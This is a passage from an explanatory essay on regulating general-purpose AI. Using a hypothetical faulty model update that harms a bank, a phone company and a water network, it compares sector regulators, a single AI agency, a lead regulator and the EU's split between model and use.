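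Banks and water companies also hold licences. The firms a financial regulator licenses are already on its register and in regular contact with its staff. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), this gives the regulator's guidance more weight than a ministry's advice to the public. Company A may have no such relationship with any regulator. Of the 101 laws, policies and other instruments the study examined, 25 govern a single sector, and all 25 came from ten of the twenty jurisdictions.

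A regulator can sometimes change the behaviour of companies it does not license. Chile's consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert interviewed for the study. That change was cheap, and anyone could check it by opening a chat. Repairing a model costs more, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether the company has done it properly.

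Company A's update can reach the bank, the phone company, the water company and the public on the same day, whereas an airport that raises its parking charges affects only its own customers. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) cites a warning from Stanford researchers that using one model for many tasks creates "single points of failure". But a corrected version can spread just as quickly, and some customers may keep the old version until they have tested the new one, which would limit the damage from a faulty update.

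Regulators therefore have to decide which updates need a new check. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that companies often update models to fix weaknesses, so slowing updates can prolong the risks that regulators want to reduce. If four regulators each took two weeks to approve an update, one after another, they would delay Company A's repair by eight weeks.

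The evidence is also more scattered than in a typical utility case. Company A has the test results and the record of what the update changed, while the signs of harm are in the bank's loan files, the phone company's call logs and the repair bill for a water main. Even full access to the model might not explain the harm, since the bank's own software, for example, might have caused the loan refusals. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that tests of a model on its own are a poor guide to what happens after a company adapts and deploys it.

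### Why 240 complaints might not lead to a case

Suppose four regulators each receive 60 complaints about AI tools in a month, and each opens a case only when it has 100. Together they have 240 complaints, but none of them opens a case.

Adding up the complaints would help, but a total of 240 would not by itself show a problem just because it is above 100. If each regulator receives 50 such complaints in a normal month, the four together receive 200, so they would open a case every month if they kept the threshold at 100.

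Pooling complaints makes a real increase easier to distinguish from chance. If complaints arrive independently, a regulator that averages 50 a month will receive 60 or more by chance about one month in eleven. Four regulators that together average 200 will receive 240 or more by chance only about one month in 300. The four together should therefore investigate a 20 per cent increase that one regulator alone could reasonably dismiss.

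For this to work, the reports must identify the model. An applicant refused a loan knows which bank refused it but probably not which model the bank used. The bank would have to record the model and its version, and the water company would have to report the burst main as a possible AI incident rather than just a broken pipe.

Guha and colleagues recommend that the American government collect reports of "adverse events" involving AI, some of them mandatory. They expect the system to need relatively little technical expertise or staff. American agencies already collect similar reports about medicines and aviation. But companies may be slow to report embarrassing faults, and one regulator would have to be responsible for reading the reports and starting investigations.

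### Sector regulators, one AI regulator or both?

Baroness Lloyd's case for relying on Britain's existing regulators has some academic support. Wang and colleagues argue that governments should generally regulate what people do with AI and the consequences, not the models. One model can write a children's story and assess a loan. The two uses share little except the model's technical features, such as its size, which are a poor guide to the risks of either. Rules for models therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

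They also warn that companies can evade technical definitions. When the EU restricted crops altered with one kind of genetic technology, seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the restricted ones.

Other supporters of using several regulators stress how varied AI is. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese compared regulating it to regulating air or water and told PYMNTS, "we are going to need multiple regulators". The Center for American Progress's *Taking Further Agency Action on AI* identifies existing powers that individual American agencies could use. Lim (2026), who examined generative AI under competition, copyright and privacy law, wants agencies to coordinate in a more structured way.

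If only sector regulators oversee general-purpose AI, a fault in the model may fall outside all their powers. The British government admitted in its 2023 white paper that foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, were "unlikely to be directly caught by any single regulator", as Teichmann (2026) notes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*. Wang and colleagues accept part of this objection. They do not want to exempt the few companies that provide these models from responsibility for harm, because those companies keep control over the models and have great influence over the businesses that depend on them. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators look at the whole chain from developer to user, but that is hard for a regulator with powers only over banks.

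A single AI regulator could follow the whole chain. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged Congress to create an agency to license the development of advanced AI (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, 2023). Such an agency could put scarce specialists in one team and would not have to wait for another regulator to investigate a model. The threat of withdrawing a company's licence would also give it the kind of influence over AI developers that financial regulators have over banks.

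In their 2024 article, Guha and colleagues advise against an AI "superregulator" because at least eight American agencies already regulate AI in areas such as medical devices, housing and hiring. A new agency would have to take over some of that work or coordinate with all of them, and it would know less about each field. It might also hire away their AI experts, who are scarce in government. Fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs entered public service in 2022. Guha and colleagues see this shortage as an obstacle to a new agency, but it is also an argument for one, because building a good team at each of eight agencies would be even harder than building one.

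Altman proposed something narrower than a superregulator for every use of AI. An agency that licensed only the most advanced models could have left the bank's loan tool to financial regulators.

Guha and colleagues also criticise many proposals for "regulatory mismatch", their term for a rule that does not fit the harm it is meant to prevent. Under American guidance, for example, selecting a protected group at less than 80 per cent of the majority group's rate counts as a sign of discrimination. A company can meet that target by removing information closely linked to race or sex from its software. If that information was also the best guide to whether people would repay a loan, the software would become less accurate without necessarily becoming fairer.

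A licence for Company A could have a similar weakness. If its conditions covered only weapons and cyberattacks, the company could meet them all and still release a model that treats missing numbers as zeros.

The goals of regulation can also conflict. Checking a loan tool for racial bias requires data about applicants' race, while privacy law encourages organisations to collect less of it. When a presidential order required American agencies to look for racial disparities in their own work, 21 of 25 reported problems with data. A single AI regulator would have to settle the conflict itself, perhaps in private. Separate regulators are more likely to argue about it in public, but a bank may receive contradictory orders before they agree.

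The EU has one authority for models and others for most uses. Teichmann defends this on the principle that duties should fall on whoever controls the relevant part of the technology, can foresee the harm, benefits from the product and can prevent the problem. A bank that uses a closed model over the internet cannot explain how the model works inside, but the model's provider may be able to. There are also few such providers, many based outside the EU, and central enforcement avoids the bottleneck that slowed data protection cases in Ireland.

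Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) make a more general version of the argument in *Mapping AI Policy*. They think policy is likely to work better the more precisely it identifies the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For the faulty update, that actor is Company A, but it would be the bank if the bank had ignored a warning from Company A about the fault.

Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the EU's division between models and systems leaves a "blind spot". The provider of a very powerful model has extensive duties, but the provider of a product built on it may have few unless the law classes the product as high-risk. Companies could therefore put powerful models into lightly regulated products. The 2026 amendment gave the AI Office more products to supervise, but it did not extend the duties for high-risk systems to ordinary chat assistants. Carey accepts that stricter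 duties for businesses that adapt models could overburden small companies.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises a related problem, which it calls "many hands". When several organisations share responsibility for a risk, each may leave it to the others. The risk can also change after a model goes on sale. A model that writes reports about water pressure becomes far more dangerous if the water company lets it control the pumps, and Company A may not know this has happened.

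Ordinary faults that affect many sectors are difficult for all three approaches. Wang and colleagues would allow rules based on a model's technical features only if rules about its use are impractical, the benefits outweigh the harms, and the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology. Odd loan refusals and a burst main might not be severe enough. The update affects too many sectors for one sector regulator to deal with, but its effects may be too mild for rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

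In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favour "management-based regulation", which could cover such faults. It requires companies to identify and manage their own risks, and regulators check how they do it. For example, Company A might need a procedure for testing updates on incomplete records. This approach allows for uses that legislators did not foresee, but the company could follow its procedure carefully and still miss the fault if nobody had thought to test for missing numbers.

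### The faulty update under four designs

No country has tried all four of the designs below on the same fault, so this comparison is based on how the older arrangements work. It assumes that regulators have enough staff. Separate remits would rely on existing laws, but for the other three designs the comparison also assumes a law that requires providers to test updates for ordinary faults. Without such a duty, a regulator might have full access to Company A's model but no grounds to order a repair.

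| | Separate remits with a memorandum | Shared power with case allocation | Lead regulator | Split between model and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices? | Each regulator sees harm in its own sector | Each sees harm in its own sector, and all receive notice when one proposes a case | The lead sees the pattern if the others send it their reports | Sector regulators see the harm and report it to the model authority |
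| Who can obtain the model evidence? | Only a regulator whose existing powers cover Company A | The regulator that takes the case | The lead | The model authority |
| Who can order a fix? | Each can restrict use in its sector, but perhaps nobody can order a repair | The regulator that takes the case | The lead, unless the others can overrule it | The model authority for the model, and sector regulators for its use |
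| Who might wait? | All of them, for another to pay for an investigation | All of them, for another to propose a case | The others, for the lead | Both sides, for the other to find the cause |
| What could Company A choose? | Which customers get a repair first | How it divides its products between companies, if the law covers only the seller | Its lead, if that depends on where it is based | Whether to sell a tool itself or through another company |

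**Separate remits with a memorandum** would be the easiest design to introduce because they need no new law. But the regulators could get evidence from Company A only if their existing powers allowed it. American agencies, for example, can often issue subpoenas, conduct audits and demand documents, according to Lawfare. Confidentiality laws might still stop a financial regulator from sharing its findings with the water regulator.

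If the regulators told the firms they oversee to stop using the model, Company A might fix it to avoid losing customers. This pressure would be strong if several large banks stopped paying at once, but much weaker if only a small water company did.

Under British competition rules, several regulators share the same powers, and one of them takes each case. Parliament could not simply copy these rules for an AI model used in many sectors, because sector regulators can use their shared powers only in their own industries. An order from the financial regulator would not fix the model where the water network uses it. Parliament would have to let the regulator that takes the case act on the model wherever people use it, or also give the shared powers to a cross-sector authority that could take such cases.

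The regulators might also find it hard to decide which of them should investigate, since none specialises in AI models. A deadline like the one in British competition law would prevent a long argument. The other regulators would need to keep their ordinary powers in the meantime, so that the water regulator could have the tool switched off before another water main burst.

Naming a lead regulator in advance would avoid that argument, and the other regulators would know where to send their complaints. Suppose the lead is the regulator whose sector spends the most on Company A's products. If banks provide 40 per cent of the company's revenue from these sectors, phone companies 35 per cent and water companies 25 per cent, the financial regulator would lead.

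A year later, phone companies might spend more than banks. The case could then move to the telecoms regulator halfway through, much as the ChatGPT case moved from Italy to Ireland. The law could prevent this by fixing the lead regulator when an investigation opens. The water regulator would still need a way to demand urgent action if the financial regulator concentrated on loan refusals.

Company A could not change its lead by moving its headquarters unless the law made location the test, as EU data protection law does.

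**Under a split between model and use**, the model authority could order Company A to repair every copy of the model, including the one in the water network. But it might not learn about the fault until sector regulators reported it, and those regulators would have to restrict dangerous uses while the model authority investigated.

Company A would have some choice of regulator even if it could not avoid the model authority. Each EU country has to set up at least one AI "sandbox", a programme in which regulators advise companies developing AI products. The European Parliament has warned that companies might choose less strict sandboxes, according to *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026). National authorities may also disagree about a product after it goes on sale. Teichmann notes that the European AI Board, which brings these authorities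 together, cannot settle such disputes with a binding decision, unlike the data protection board.

The hardest question would be whether the model or the bank had caused the loan refusals. Company A could argue that the bank should have checked for missing payslips, and the bank could blame the update. The two regulators could test this together by running the same incomplete applications through the old and new versions of the model, each with and without the bank's software.

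If the new version went wrong even without the bank's software, the model authority should order a repair. If both versions went wrong only with the bank's software, the financial regulator should deal with the bank. If the refusals appeared only when the new version and the bank's software ran together, a change to either could solve the problem, and the regulators would have to agree which company should make it.
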